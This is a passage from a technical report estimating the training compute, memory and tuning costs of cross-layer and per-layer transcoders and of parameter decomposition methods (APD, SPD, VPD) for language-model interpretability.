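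The size of the target model and the amount of training text can affect training cost more than the choice between PLTs and CLTs. The largest estimate in the table is for a set of PLTs, and it is over 200 times the estimate for the Llama 3.2 1B CLT because the target model is larger and the training text is much longer.

That estimate is also the least certain, because it is unclear how many tokens the transcoders were trained on. The researchers, who worked mostly at Meta, trained for four epochs, or passes through their 10-billion-token dataset, which would be 40 billion tokens. Their loss levelled off after 4,000 steps, but the batch size of 4,096 could count either tokens or chunks of text. If it counts tokens, 4,000 steps is only 16 million tokens, and four epochs would take almost 10 million steps. It more likely counts chunks, because each GPU processed 32 at a time. With chunks of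 512 tokens, the loss would have levelled off after about 8 billion tokens, and with chunks of 2,048, after about 34 billion. The researchers give no chunk length, so the 4,000 steps are of little use for estimating how many tokens another project needs. A single pass over the 10 billion tokens would take an estimated $2.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs.

The two entries from Shabalin and Piotrowski imply different training times per layer. At three GPU-hours per layer, a full set of PLTs for Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, should take about 100 GPU-hours. They trained five sets in 140 GPU-hours, which is less than one GPU-hour per layer. The runs may have had different settings. Another likely reason is that their code builds on Sparsify, an open-source library that computes activations during training. A single-layer run therefore needs its own forward passes through the target model, while a full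 set can share each forward pass across all 34 layers.

Public figures for larger models are scarce. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) studied seven open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. Training its new transcoders took about 800 B200 GPU-hours, roughly equivalent to 1,800 H100 GPU-hours based on the GPUs' peak ratings for 16-bit arithmetic. Open transcoders already existed for three of the seven models, so the new ones presumably cover some of the other four. Among the CLTs in the table, only Anthropic's are for models with more than 2 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues have since released Gemma Scope 2, which includes transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters.

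### Failed and exploratory runs

The 800 hours include debugging, which most published figures leave out. Shabalin and Piotrowski give one of the few full accounts of a project's compute. Training a single-layer transcoder took them about 3 GPU-hours, but all their runs and sweeps on that layer took about 300. Sweeps with a different activation function took another 225 to 350. They estimate that the whole project took 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours, not counting exploratory runs that produced no reported results.

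Their paper compared transcoders, so it required more runs than a project that needs only one good set. Still, a lab that budgets for only the final run will almost certainly exceed its budget. Training CLTs for several target models also multiplies the compute required. Harrasse and colleagues released CLTs for nine multilingual models and three fine-tuned ones, which was feasible because the largest of those models has about 180 million parameters.

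### Choosing the number of features

Many groups set the number of features per layer to 32 times the width of the residual stream. Both CLTs from Draye and colleagues and the PLTs for Llama 3.1 8B follow this rule. The open Qwen3 PLTs have 163,840 features per layer at every model size, which is 32 times the width of the largest model and 160 times that of the smallest.

The rule gives a quick estimate of a transcoder's size. A standard transformer layer has about $12d^2$ parameters, a third of them in attention and the rest in the MLP. If $F = 32d$, a set of PLTs has about five times as many parameters as the target model, and a CLT has about $1.3(L+3)$ times as many, which is more than 80 times as many for a 60-layer model. The actual ratios are usually somewhat lower, because vocabulary tables add to the target model's size and many recent models have wider MLP layers.

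Depth can matter more than the number of features. BluelightAI's CLT for Qwen3-1.7B has only 20,480 features per layer, less than a third as many as Draye and colleagues' CLT for Llama 3.2 1B. But Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and Llama 3.2 1B has 16, and both models are 2,048 wide, so the two CLTs are nearly the same size, at an estimated 18 and 20 billion parameters respectively.

It's not clear how much a lab gains from more features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with 32,000 to 1 million features on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active per token. They then retrained them from a different random starting point and counted the features that had a close match in the second run. They found 9,800 matches with 32,000 features and 22,000 with 1 million. Using about 32 times as many features, and about 32 times the compute per token, thus produced only a little over twice as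 many reproducible features.

They also found that the features which don't correspond to single neurons stayed fairly close to their random starting values. This could mean that the MLP layer contains no further stable structure for the features to find. It could also mean that the features needed more training. On average, a feature fires

$$\frac{D \times \text{L0 per layer}}{F}$$

times during a run. With the same tokens and 64 active features, each feature in the widest transcoder gets about a thirty-second as many examples to learn from as a feature in the narrowest. Training the widest one for much longer would help tell these explanations apart, at a cost that few groups would want to pay for a single layer.

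### Choosing the number of tokens

Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, but slightly more slowly. They call this a rough best guess based on earlier experiments. If the batch size stays the same, doubling the number of features also nearly doubles the number of training tokens, so compute almost quadruples.

Because compute rises steeply with the number of features, small trial runs need relatively little. A CLT with half as many features takes a little over a quarter of the compute, and one with a quarter as many takes about a fifteenth. A lab could train a series of ever smaller CLTs with an estimated third to a half of the compute needed for the full-size one, and use them to choose the sparsity penalty and learning rate. Neither setting carries over unchanged to a larger CLT. Ameisen and colleagues scaled the learning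 rate roughly as one over the square root of the FLOPs. On Claude 3.5 Haiku they also raised the sparsity penalty for larger CLTs, because L0 otherwise grew with size.

Published CLTs were trained on different numbers of tokens per feature, counting features over all layers. The Llama CLT from Draye and colleagues used about 290. The largest runs by Ameisen and colleagues used about 300 on their 18-layer model and 530 on Haiku, and their plans for the Gemma models come to 500 and 600. BluelightAI used about 1,300. None of these groups has shown that its ratio is the best, but a plan to use well under 300 tokens per feature would be unusual and would need a reason.

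### Signs that a transcoder needs more training

A training loss that is still falling when the run ends is the simplest sign that a transcoder is undertrained. Rare features can have problems even when the loss is flat.

Dead features, which never fire, take as much dense arithmetic as any others, so if 30% of a transcoder's features are dead, about 30% of its training compute is being wasted. Training on more tokens won't necessarily revive them, because a feature that never fires gets no learning signal from the reconstruction error. Most groups therefore add a term to the loss. Harrasse and colleagues penalise each feature according to how far its input falls below its firing threshold, which pushes inactive features towards firing. The PLTs for Llama 3.1 8B had a similar mechanism for any feature that had not fired for 10 million tokens. Such a cut-off can also misclassify working features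 for rare concepts as dead, since a feature that fires on average once in 20 million tokens will often go 10 million tokens without firing.

Too strong a sparsity penalty or too many features can also cause many features to die. In the GPT-2 run by Draye and colleagues, features kept dying as the penalty rose, and training longer under the same penalty might not have made them active again.

An L0 that is still changing at the end of training is a clearer warning that the run was too short. Draye and colleagues raise the sparsity penalty gradually, so a CLT starts with far too many active features and has fewer as it trains. On Llama 3.2 1B, L0 fell below 100 about a third of the way through and kept falling to a final mean of 22.5. The GPT-2 run ended at 10. If these are averages per layer, the totals for the whole model are about 360 and 120, roughly in line with the low hundreds that Ameisen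 and colleagues aim for. Stopping the Llama run halfway would have produced a much denser CLT and graphs that are harder to read. This check doesn't work for TopK transcoders, because their L0 is fixed from the start.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the MLP outputs that the transcoder reproduces. It is easy to misread on its own. On GPT-2 it peaked early and then fell as the penalty increased, so an unfinished CLT can score higher than a finished one. Both finished CLTs reached about 75%. Scores are comparable only at a similar L0, because a transcoder with more active features reconstructs the outputs more accurately even if its training was no better. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoder explained 83% of the variance with 64 active features per token and 80% with 32.

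Low explained variance at a normal L0 could result from too few tokens, too few features or a poor learning rate. The most direct test is to keep training with the penalty held at its final value and see whether explained variance improves. Extending the Llama run by a tenth would have taken about 14 more GPU-hours.

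## Lowering the cost of transcoder training

The training estimates so far include the arithmetic for every feature on every token, although only a few hundred of a cross-layer transcoder's million or so features are active at once. The first saving to try is to skip the arithmetic for inactive features. A lab can also divide the work among chips more efficiently, start from existing transcoders, or use fewer decoder weights. Most of these savings help CLTs more than PLTs, because decoders make up most of a CLT's weights.

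### Skipping inactive features

A feature with an activation of zero adds nothing to the reconstruction, so GPU routines called sparse kernels can skip its decoder weights. They can also skip inactive features in the backward pass, for both the decoder and the encoder. Only the encoder's forward pass has to cover every feature, because it determines which ones are active.

A dense CLT takes about $3L(L+3)Fd$ FLOPs per token. With sparse kernels everywhere, nearly all that remains is the encoder's forward pass, at $2LFd$, so FLOPs grow linearly with depth instead of quadratically. The Llama 3.2 1B CLT would take an estimated 28 times fewer FLOPs. PLTs would take only six times fewer, so the two designs would need about the same FLOPs for the same number of features. McDougall and colleagues report roughly linear growth for the multi-layer models in Gemma Scope 2. Ameisen and colleagues, who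 had not implemented sparse kernels, expected them to save a factor of at most half the number of layers. The formula gives a similar factor if the encoder's backward pass stays dense.

Sparse kernels reduce FLOPs much more than they reduce time. Dense multiplication fetches a decoder row from memory and reuses it for many tokens. A sparse kernel fetches rows separately for each token and uses each two-byte number in only one multiplication and one addition, which is one FLOP per byte. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so a sparse kernel could perform at most 3.4 trillion FLOPs per second, or 0.3% of the H100's rated speed for dense arithmetic. By this estimate, sparse kernels are faster than dense multiplication only when fewer than about 0.3% of features are active.

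Draye and colleagues measured a stricter limit. Their sparse routine broke even with dense multiplication at about 20, 50 and 100 active features when the dictionary was 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the residual stream, which is 0.12 to 0.15% of the features. Their choice of routine, PyTorch's `embedding_bag`, probably explains much of the gap. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath (2025) timed a forward pass at 1.87 seconds with `embedding_bag`, 0.84 with kernels from OpenAI and Meta, and 0.87 with PyTorch's `torch.sparse` in its CSR format. `torch.sparse` also handles a varying number of active features more easily, and switching to it might roughly double the break-even points.

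Sparse kernels save the least when the dictionary is narrow. The Llama CLT finished with a mean L0 of 22.5, apparently per layer. That is far below the break-even point for a dictionary 32 times the model's width, but slightly above it for one 8 times the width. Sparse kernels also save less when the target L0 is higher. Lindsey and colleagues advise training with five to ten times as many active features as the finished attribution graph should have, and then pruning the graph. For a 16-layer model and a finished graph with 150 active features per token, that means training with 47 to 94 active features per layer. Sparse kernels would then save little unless the dictionary is very wide.

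Sparse kernels also can't help early in a JumpReLU run, when too many features are active. TopK transcoders don't have this dense phase. The Llama run used JumpReLU, and its L0 reached the break-even point about a third of the way through. Even if L0 had then dropped straight to its final value, sparse kernels would have cut total decoding time by only about half. Arithmetic probably wasn't the bottleneck in that run, so faster data loading would likely have helped more.

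JumpReLU adds another complication because its threshold is a step, whose exact gradient doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower it. Training therefore uses an approximation, the straight-through estimator, which also gives some inactive features a gradient. A kernel that skips inactive features omits these gradients. Ameisen and colleagues thought omitting them might not matter, or that a different nonlinearity might avoid the problem, but they didn't test either idea. The omission probably matters less when the estimator covers only a narrow band around the threshold, as in Gemma Scope 2, which uses a bandwidth of 0.001.

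Once decoding is sparse, the encoder accounts for most of the remaining arithmetic. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has experimented with product-key encoders, which replace the large encoder with two small ones and assign each feature to a pair of their outputs, so two sets of 256 outputs are enough for 65,536 features. But such an encoder can't represent every combination of active features.

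### Dividing the features among chips

The Llama CLT has an estimated 20.4 billion parameters. With 16-bit weights and gradients and Adam's two running averages at 32 bits, it needs about 245 gigabytes, three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. Feature sharding gives each chip a share of the features, along with their encoder and decoder weights. One training step then works as follows:

1. Every chip receives the same batch of recorded MLP inputs and outputs.
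2. Each chip computes the activations of its own features and their contribution to the reconstruction.
3. The chips add their contributions together and share the total. This operation is called an all-reduce.
4. Each chip compares the full reconstruction with the recorded outputs, computes gradients for its own features and updates their weights.

To reduce communication between chips, McDougall and colleagues split the decoder weights across many chips and split the data as little as possible. The chips then exchange only reconstructions, about half a gigabyte per step for the Llama CLT. Under data parallelism, the usual alternative, each chip has a complete copy of the transcoder, processes different tokens and shares its gradients with the others. Even if a copy could fit on one chip, those gradients would come to 41 gigabytes per step.

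Ameisen and colleagues found equal FLOPs per chip for CLTs and PLTs because they reserve a fixed fraction of each chip's memory for parameters. A chip therefore holds the same number of parameters for either design, and its FLOPs depend only on that number and the batch size. A CLT with as many features as a PLT has more parameters, so it needs more chips. Network traffic differs because the chips have to add up outputs of different sizes. A PLT shard contributes to one layer's output, which is $d$ numbers per token, while a CLT shard can contribute to the outputs of all $L$ layers, which is $Ld$ numbers per token.

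This extra traffic hardly matters inside one server but could matter a lot across several. For a CLT trained on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, each reconstruction of a batch of 8,192 tokens would take up 7.2 gigabytes at 16 bits. An all-reduce typically makes each chip send about twice that, which would take an estimated 0.3 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. If each chip held 5 billion parameters and ran at half its rated speed, the arithmetic would take 0.5 seconds. The transfers could therefore lengthen each step by more than half unless they overlapped with the arithmetic. For a PLT, the transfer would take about 5 milliseconds.

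Ameisen and colleagues proposed a way to remove the all-reduce but had not implemented it. The encoder stays divided by feature, but each chip takes a slice of the output dimensions and holds every feature's decoder weights for that slice. The chips exchange their active features in an operation called an all-to-all, and each can then compute its part of the reconstruction error without further communication. The backward pass needs another exchange. With about 360 active features per token, the Llama CLT would send an estimated 2 kilobytes per token in the forward pass instead of 66, assuming six bytes for each feature's index and value. Above roughly 11,000 active features per token, the new scheme would send more data than the all-reduce, so it suits TopK better than the early stages of JumpReLU training.

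EleutherAI has since built a version of this scheme. Lindsey and colleagues report a benchmark of it on four A40 GPUs, with 524,288 features and 64 active per token. It reached 47.8% utilisation, compared with 40% when the decoder was divided by feature, and a faster TopK routine raised its utilisation to 53.8%. The gain should be larger between servers, where links are slower, but the benchmark didn't test this because all four GPUs were in one server.

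EleutherAI's code computes activations during training, which avoids caching them on disk but rules out shuffling them. Lindsey and colleagues found that skipping the shuffle had little effect on the final result, although training was less stable. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that it made results significantly worse. Batch size might explain the difference, since large batches already mix text from many documents.

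When the features are divided across chips, TopK has to compare activations between chips to find the largest ones overall. Google DeepMind developed a version for CLTs that avoids this by having each chip select an equal share of the active features. The researchers were unsure how much this harms the result. Near-duplicate features on different chips could both stay active, because each chip selects its features separately.

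Memory savings also reduce network traffic, because a smaller CLT fits on fewer servers. Lindsey and colleagues could store the weights in 16 bits, but training usually became unstable unless they kept Adam's averages in 32 bits. They had some success dropping momentum, one of the two averages. This would reduce the Llama CLT's memory from 245 to about 163 gigabytes. McDougall and colleagues also trained without momentum.

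### Starting from single-layer transcoders

A CLT that starts from random weights has to learn all its features from scratch, even if someone has already trained PLTs for the same model. McDougall and colleagues started from their PLTs instead. Simply combining the PLTs worked poorly because the same concept often has a feature in several layers, so the combined model started with many near-copies of the same features.

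The solution goes through the layers from first to last. Matryoshka training had ordered the features of the single-layer models so that the first few thousand form a usable dictionary by themselves. At each layer, the procedure takes features from the front of this ordering. It compares the direction each one writes with the directions that features in later layers read, and crosses off the later features that match best. A strong match suggests that the later feature mostly detects what the earlier one has written. The procedure skips the crossed-off features when it reaches their layers.

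The combined model still has more active features than a CLT should. Forcing L0 down at once could make training unstable, so the L0 target starts at the sum of the L0 values that the selected features had in their single-layer models. It then falls to the intended value over 50,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens at a batch size of 4,096.

McDougall and colleagues say that starting from single-layer features shortens training, but they don't say by how much. As evidence, they point to a crosscoder whose decoder directions stayed fairly similar to their starting values throughout training, which they take as a sign that the single-layer features were a good approximation. This evidence is weak, because the directions could also have stayed similar if training had trouble moving them. Training two CLTs on the same data, one with this initialization and one without, would show how many tokens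 the method saves.

The saving also depends on whether the PLTs already exist. With dense arithmetic, training a set of PLTs for a 16-layer model takes about a fifth of the FLOPs of training a CLT with the same number of features and tokens. Training PLTs only to initialize a CLT would therefore save compute only if it shortened the CLT run by more than a fifth. With sparse kernels, the two designs need similar FLOPs, so whether to train PLTs first would depend on how much easier they are to train in parallel. Some models, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3, already have open transcoders that can be used as the starting point without further PLT training.

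Even with sparse kernels, sharding and this head start, McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, they instead trained crosscoders that each cover four layers.

### Using fewer decoder weights

Sparse kernels reduce arithmetic, but every decoder matrix still has to be in some chip's memory. The table gives estimates of how much several designs would save, with parameter counts as multiples of the count for a PLT set with the same number of features. The estimates are for dictionaries 32 times as wide as the residual stream.

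| Design | 16 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLT | 4.8 | 15.8 |
| Features write to their own layer and the next three | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Linear maps between layers, shared by all features | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| One decoder per reading layer or per writing layer | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A smaller CLT needs to perform at least as well as PLTs of the same size, as ordinary CLTs generally do. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs had higher replacement scores than PLTs with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically so. The replacement score is the share of the influence in an attribution graph that comes from input tokens rather than reconstruction errors.

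**Writing to fewer layers.** The simplest change is to limit how far ahead features can write, which Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the share of a feature's decoder norm that goes to later layers in open CLTs on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. If the share is high, removing all the later decoders would discard most of what the feature writes. But a high share doesn't show how far ahead the feature needs to write, since a feature that wrote equally to its own layer and the next five would have a share above 80%. Measuring the norm layer by layer would show whether a short window is enough.

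Training a CLT on fewer layers also reduces the compute required. *Chessformer* (2026), a study of chess-playing models, trained one on only two neighbouring layers because compute was limited and those layers had looked the most interpretable. Researchers can use such a CLT to study the chosen layers, but not to trace a computation through the rest of the model.

**Sharing decoders.** Curt Tigges's open-source library *Cross-Layer Coding* lets all the features that read at one layer use the same decoder for all the layers they write to. Alternatively, each layer that features write to can have one decoder for the features from all earlier layers. Either option reduces the number of decoders for GPT-2 small from 78 to 12.

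Lindsey and colleagues tested both kinds of sharing. Their incremental CLT has one decoder per writing layer, and a feature's activity accumulates from layer to layer. It can use as few FLOPs as PLTs with the same total number of features, although its activations need more memory. By itself, it did only about as well as PLTs of equal size, so there was no reason to prefer it to the simpler PLTs. Adding a skip connection brought it about level with ordinary CLTs of equal size, making this version the most promising of the tested options. Sharing one decoder per reading layer didn't do better, even with adjustable scales and offsets for each writing layer.

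**Sharing the maps between layers.** Ameisen and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) might come from linear maps that carry features' outputs from one layer to another, with the same map for every feature. They had not tested this, but estimated that it would cut the CLT for Llama 3.2 1B from 20.4 billion parameters to 4.8 billion. A shared map would fail wherever two features write similar directions at one layer but need different effects at later layers.

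Skip transcoders are the closest design with published results, because their linear paths also carry earlier features' outputs forward. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that skip connections improved PLTs' reconstruction but not their replacement scores, possibly because the linear path also carries errors forward. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections helped somewhat, but less than a CLT did. McDougall and colleagues saw better attribution graphs with skip connections, but show this for only one prompt.

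**Low-rank factors.** Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, built crosscoders in which features share a limited set of directions. In the simpler of their two versions, number $j$ in the direction that feature $i$ writes at layer $\ell$ is

$$D_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\,U_{ir}\,V_{\ell r}$$

Here $W$ contains $R$ shared directions, $U$ sets the weight of each direction in each feature, and $V$ adjusts these weights for each layer. The decoder needs $R(d+F+L)$ parameters instead of $LFd$. The encoder has the same structure.

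Their main experiments didn't save parameters or training time, because they chose $R$ to match an ordinary crosscoder's parameter count, and training took slightly longer. On Pythia-410M, they also cut the parameters to a half, a quarter and an eighth. At an eighth, the simpler version's squared error rose from about 0.032 to 0.045, still roughly level with a full-size ordinary crosscoder's 0.05. The more flexible version did better on most classification tests at full size, but its error rose to 0.083 at an eighth. Classification accuracy also fell as they reduced the rank.

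An eightfold cut at similar error would be a large saving if it carried over to CLTs, but Demou and colleagues tested it only on crosscoders, with eight layers and 16,384 features. Crosscoder decoders may have more in common across layers, because they reconstruct the residual stream, which changes gradually, while CLT decoders reconstruct what each MLP layer adds. Rare features could also be the first to be reconstructed less accurately, since a small set of shared directions will mostly fit the common ones. Repeating the rank test on a GPT-2 CLT, with replacement scores as well as squared error, would check both concerns. It would take little compute, since the full-size run that Draye and colleagues published took only about 40 GPU-hours.

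## Estimating the cost of parameter decomposition

Most of the savings for transcoders don't carry over to parameter decomposition, which has to keep running the target model with different parts weakened or deleted. The three versions of the method differ in how much memory the parts take up and how many of these runs each training step requires.

### APD: a full copy of the model for every component

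*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component has its own value for every parameter in the target model.

A training step starts by running the target model. APD then uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, adds up the $k$ components with the highest estimates, and runs the model again with only those. One loss term pushes the second output towards the first. Others keep the sum of all components close to the original weights and push each component's matrices towards low rank.

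APD takes few passes but a lot of memory. The small language model that VPD later decomposed has 28.3 million parameters in its weight matrices, which take up about 0.1 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Splitting it into 1,000 APD components would take 28.3 billion parameters. Storing these with their gradients and Adam's two running averages would take an estimated 450 gigabytes.

APD was also hard to tune. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, it recovered the known mechanisms of toy models only within a very narrow range of settings. The researcher has to choose $k$ in advance, but nobody knows how many components an input to a real language model should need, so finding a good value could take many runs.

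### SPD: smaller parts but more passes

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) solves the memory problem with rank-one subcomponents. A subcomponent of a 768-by-3,072 matrix takes only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. An APD component of the same model would have over 7,000 times as many. This comparison slightly overstates SPD's advantage, because one mechanism may need several subcomponents, which someone then has to group.

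SPD also removes the need to choose $k$, since the causal importance function learns how many subcomponents each input needs. In the original version, this function took little compute because each subcomponent had its own tiny network, whose only input was a number measuring how strongly the current activation matched the subcomponent's reading direction.

Masking takes most of the compute in SPD. SPD runs the model with random masks on all weight matrices at once, and one random sample per step is enough. But this gives a noisy training signal, so SPD adds a layerwise loss that masks one matrix at a time and compares the model's final output with the original model's. A model with 24 weight matrices therefore needs 25 masked passes per step. On VPD's target model, the layerwise loss alone would take an estimated 6.4 billion FLOPs per token, assuming each backward pass stops at the masked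 matrix. That is about as much as an entire VPD training step takes per token.

The layerwise loss also scales badly. Doubling the number of layers doubles both the number of matrices to mask and the time each pass takes, so the compute grows with the square of the depth. This mattered little in the original SPD experiments, which used only toy models.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They kept the computation manageable by using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents, and suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as a decomposition of a single layer, although the losses in the original paper use several layers.

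Christensen and Smith made two changes that anticipated VPD. With so little data, most subcomponents were not needed, and training could use them to build a new circuit instead of describing the existing one. To discourage this, they masked a different random subset of layers each time. They also gave the causal importance function a small attention network, because a word's importance can depend on the words around it. This increased the compute needed to run the function.

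### One VPD training step

VPD replaces SPD's two random-mask losses with a single pass. For each token, it draws a number between 1 and the number of weight matrices, picks that many matrices at random and masks only those. Some tokens have one matrix masked and others have all 24, so one pass covers both of SPD's cases and many in between.

VPD then uses some of the saved compute to run an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most harmful masks. Bushnaq and colleagues added it because random masks only test the average case. When they trained without an adversary, they could find masks that deleted only supposedly unimportant subcomponents but still made the model's output worse than random.

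One training step works as follows:

1. The frozen target model runs on a batch of text. Training keeps its output and the activation that enters each of the 24 weight matrices.
2. The causal importance function reads all 24 activations for every token and outputs 38,912 numbers, one for each subcomponent.
3. The model runs with random masks on a random subset of the matrices.
4. The adversary runs the masked model two more times. After each run, a backward pass shows which mask changes would do the most damage, and the adversary makes them. It can weaken a subcomponent only as far as the causal importance function says is harmless.
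5. The model runs once more with the adversary's masks.
6. Backward passes go through the runs in steps 3 and 5 and then through the causal importance function. They provide the gradients for updating the subcomponents and the function, and they also give the adversary a third update.

That makes six forward passes and five backward passes. The target model and the causal importance function each run forward once, and the masked model runs forward four times. Every forward pass except the target model's has a matching backward pass.

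The adversary would need many more passes if it started from scratch on every batch, so VPD carries the masks over from one batch to the next and keeps improving them. Bushnaq and colleagues call this efficient but unprincipled, since the masks could get stuck in a state that no longer does much harm. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore start the adversary from scratch and give it more steps.

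### The cost of the published run

Bushnaq and colleagues published enough settings to estimate the training compute. The sizes are:

- **Target model:** 28.3 million parameters in the 24 weight matrices and 38.6 million in the vocabulary table, or 66.9 million in total.
- **Subcomponents:** each MLP matrix has 3,072 or 3,584 subcomponents of 3,840 numbers, and each attention matrix has 512 or 1,024 subcomponents of 1,536 numbers. Over four layers, this comes to 121 million parameters.
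- **Causal importance function:** eight transformer layers with a width of 2,048 have 403 million parameters. The input projection adds $27{,}648 \times 2{,}048 \approx 57$ million and the output layer adds $2{,}048 \times 38{,}912 \approx 80$ million, for a total of 539 million.
- **Training text:** $400{,}000 \text{ steps} \times 64 \text{ sequences} \times 512 \text{ tokens} \approx 13.1$ billion tokens.

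Training the subcomponents and the causal importance function takes the usual six FLOPs per parameter per token. The vocabulary table is frozen and needs no weight gradients, so a forward and backward pass through it takes only four. The adversary's two extra rounds also need no weight gradients, because they change only the masks.

| Part of the training step | Calculation | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
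| Target model, forward only | 2 × 66.9 million | 0.13 billion |
| Causal importance function | 6 × 539 million | 3.23 billion |
| Random-mask pass | 6 × 121 million + 4 × 38.6 million | 0.88 billion |
| Two adversary rounds | 2 × 4 × (121 million + 38.6 million) | 1.28 billion |
| Final adversarial pass | 6 × 121 million + 4 × 38.6 million | 0.88 billion |
| Total | | 6.4 billion |

Over 13.1 billion tokens, the decomposition takes about $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs in total. Pretraining the target model used 100,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, or 52.4 billion tokens, which took about $6 \times 66.9\text{ million} \times 52.4\text{ billion} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. Decomposing the model took about four times as much compute as pretraining it, even though the decomposition used a quarter as many tokens.

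This estimate assumes that every masked pass computes all the subcomponents, including those of matrices outside the random subset. It omits the comparisons between tokens in attention. It also omits the Δ-components, which are what remains of each original matrix after subtracting its subcomponents. The masks apply to the Δ-components too, and including these components would raise the estimate by at most about 9%.

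Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) use different counting rules in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They include attention and count every backward pass as twice the FLOPs of its forward pass, even where the weights are frozen. These rules give a similar estimate for the VPD run: $9.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, or 4.4 times the FLOPs used to pretrain the target.

They also decomposed the same model on a narrower set of text and estimated that this took about 7% of the compute of the full VPD run. As a check, applying their rules to the narrower run's published settings gives $6.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, which is 7% of $9.7 \times 10^{19}$. The calculation assumes three adversarial passes per step once the adversary switches on, a fifth of the way through training. Leaving out the adversary's extra rounds would bring the VPD estimate closer to $7 \times 10^{19}$, but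 the total should include them because the run performs that computation.

The VPD run would take an estimated 50 to 120 GPU-hours on H100s running at 20 to 50% of their rated peak. That is a modest amount of compute for a lab, but it is large relative to the size of the target model. The CLT for Llama 3.2 1B took less than half as many FLOPs, though that model is 18 times as big as VPD's target. However, VPD covers the attention matrices, which the CLT leaves out.

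Memory was probably a bigger constraint than one would expect from the parameter counts. The adversary keeps a separate number for every subcomponent and Δ-component at every token position in the batch, or $64 \times 512 \times 38{,}936 \approx 1.3$ billion numbers, about twice the number of parameters VPD trains. Including gradients and Adam's averages, all at 32 bits, the adversary needs an estimated 20 gigabytes and the trained parameters need about 11. Unlike the memory for the parameters, the adversary's memory grows with the batch size.

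### What drives the cost up with model size

The causal importance function accounts for half of the estimate and has 19 times as many parameters as the matrices it helps to decompose. It is this large because it takes input from every layer at once. The 24 activations total 27,648 numbers per token, which the function compresses into its own residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues made that stream 2,048 wide, compared with 768 in the target model, to leave room for information from all the layers.

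Doubling the number of layers in the target would double the size of the function's input and output. If the function also became twice as deep, it would have twice as many parameters. If its residual stream also had to become twice as wide, its transformer layers would have eight times as many parameters in total. Nobody has established which of these changes a larger target would need.

The current design may use more compute than it needs. The recommended depth for the function is between half and twice that of the target, and the published run used the upper limit. Using four layers instead of eight would have saved an estimated 19% of the total compute. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not explored this setting as much as others. They suspect that a more sophisticated architecture would predict better than their ordinary transformer, which might also allow a smaller network.

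The adversary could also require more compute, because deeper models may need more adversarial steps. On this model, each extra step adds about 0.64 billion FLOPs per token, or 10% of the total. Using twenty steps instead of three would make the run take 2.7 times as much compute.

The extra steps may be useful even at the current size. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition against fresh adversaries and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 adversarial steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They don't think complete robustness is desirable, since a strong enough adversary can exploit tiny, random interference between parts of a model that are not really in use. But they think much more robustness is achievable, and they hope to get it from a better search procedure, which could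 concentrate on combinations of subcomponents that matter elsewhere in the batch. This would make each step more effective instead of adding more steps.

The number of subcomponents matters less. The published run started with 38,912, more than it needed, and only about 10,000 ended up doing anything meaningful. Starting with half as many would have saved an estimated 23% of the compute. The advice in the training recipe is to stay within about a factor of two of the true number, but a lab learns that number only after a trial run.

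### Tuning and repeated runs

A new target model usually requires new values for six settings. Bushnaq and colleagues say three need the most tuning: the learning rate, the adversary's learning rate, and the strength of the penalty on causal importance. Too strong a penalty makes the decomposition collapse, and too weak a penalty leaves too many subcomponents active. The other three are the number of subcomponents, the penalty on the Δ-components, and an extra penalty on subcomponents that many inputs need.

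These settings also affect one another. The best learning rate for the adversary depends on the main learning rate, and raising the extra penalty on frequently used subcomponents may require lowering the main penalty. Trying every combination of three values for each of the three most sensitive settings would take 27 full-length runs and an estimated $2.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, over 100 times the compute used to pretrain the target. Varying one setting at a time would take only seven runs, or $5.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, but could miss a good combination.

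Stopping bad runs early can reduce the compute needed for the search. The penalty changes shape gradually throughout training, so L0 starts high and keeps falling until the end. L0 halfway through is therefore a poor guide to its final value. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend watching the importance penalty instead, which predicts the final L0 better. They also leave the weights on the two reconstruction losses fixed at 0.5, which removes two settings from the search.

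Even without tuning, the published work took far more compute than its main run. The comparisons in the paper also used:

- five runs with different random seeds
- three runs with half, double and quadruple the number of subcomponents
- one run without the adversary
- one run with an additional loss on hidden activations

If all of these ran for the full 400,000 steps, the published runs total about $1.0 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, 12 times the headline figure. A team can skip most of them if it only wants a decomposition, but not if it wants to know whether its results depend on the random seed.

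### Decomposing on a subset of the data

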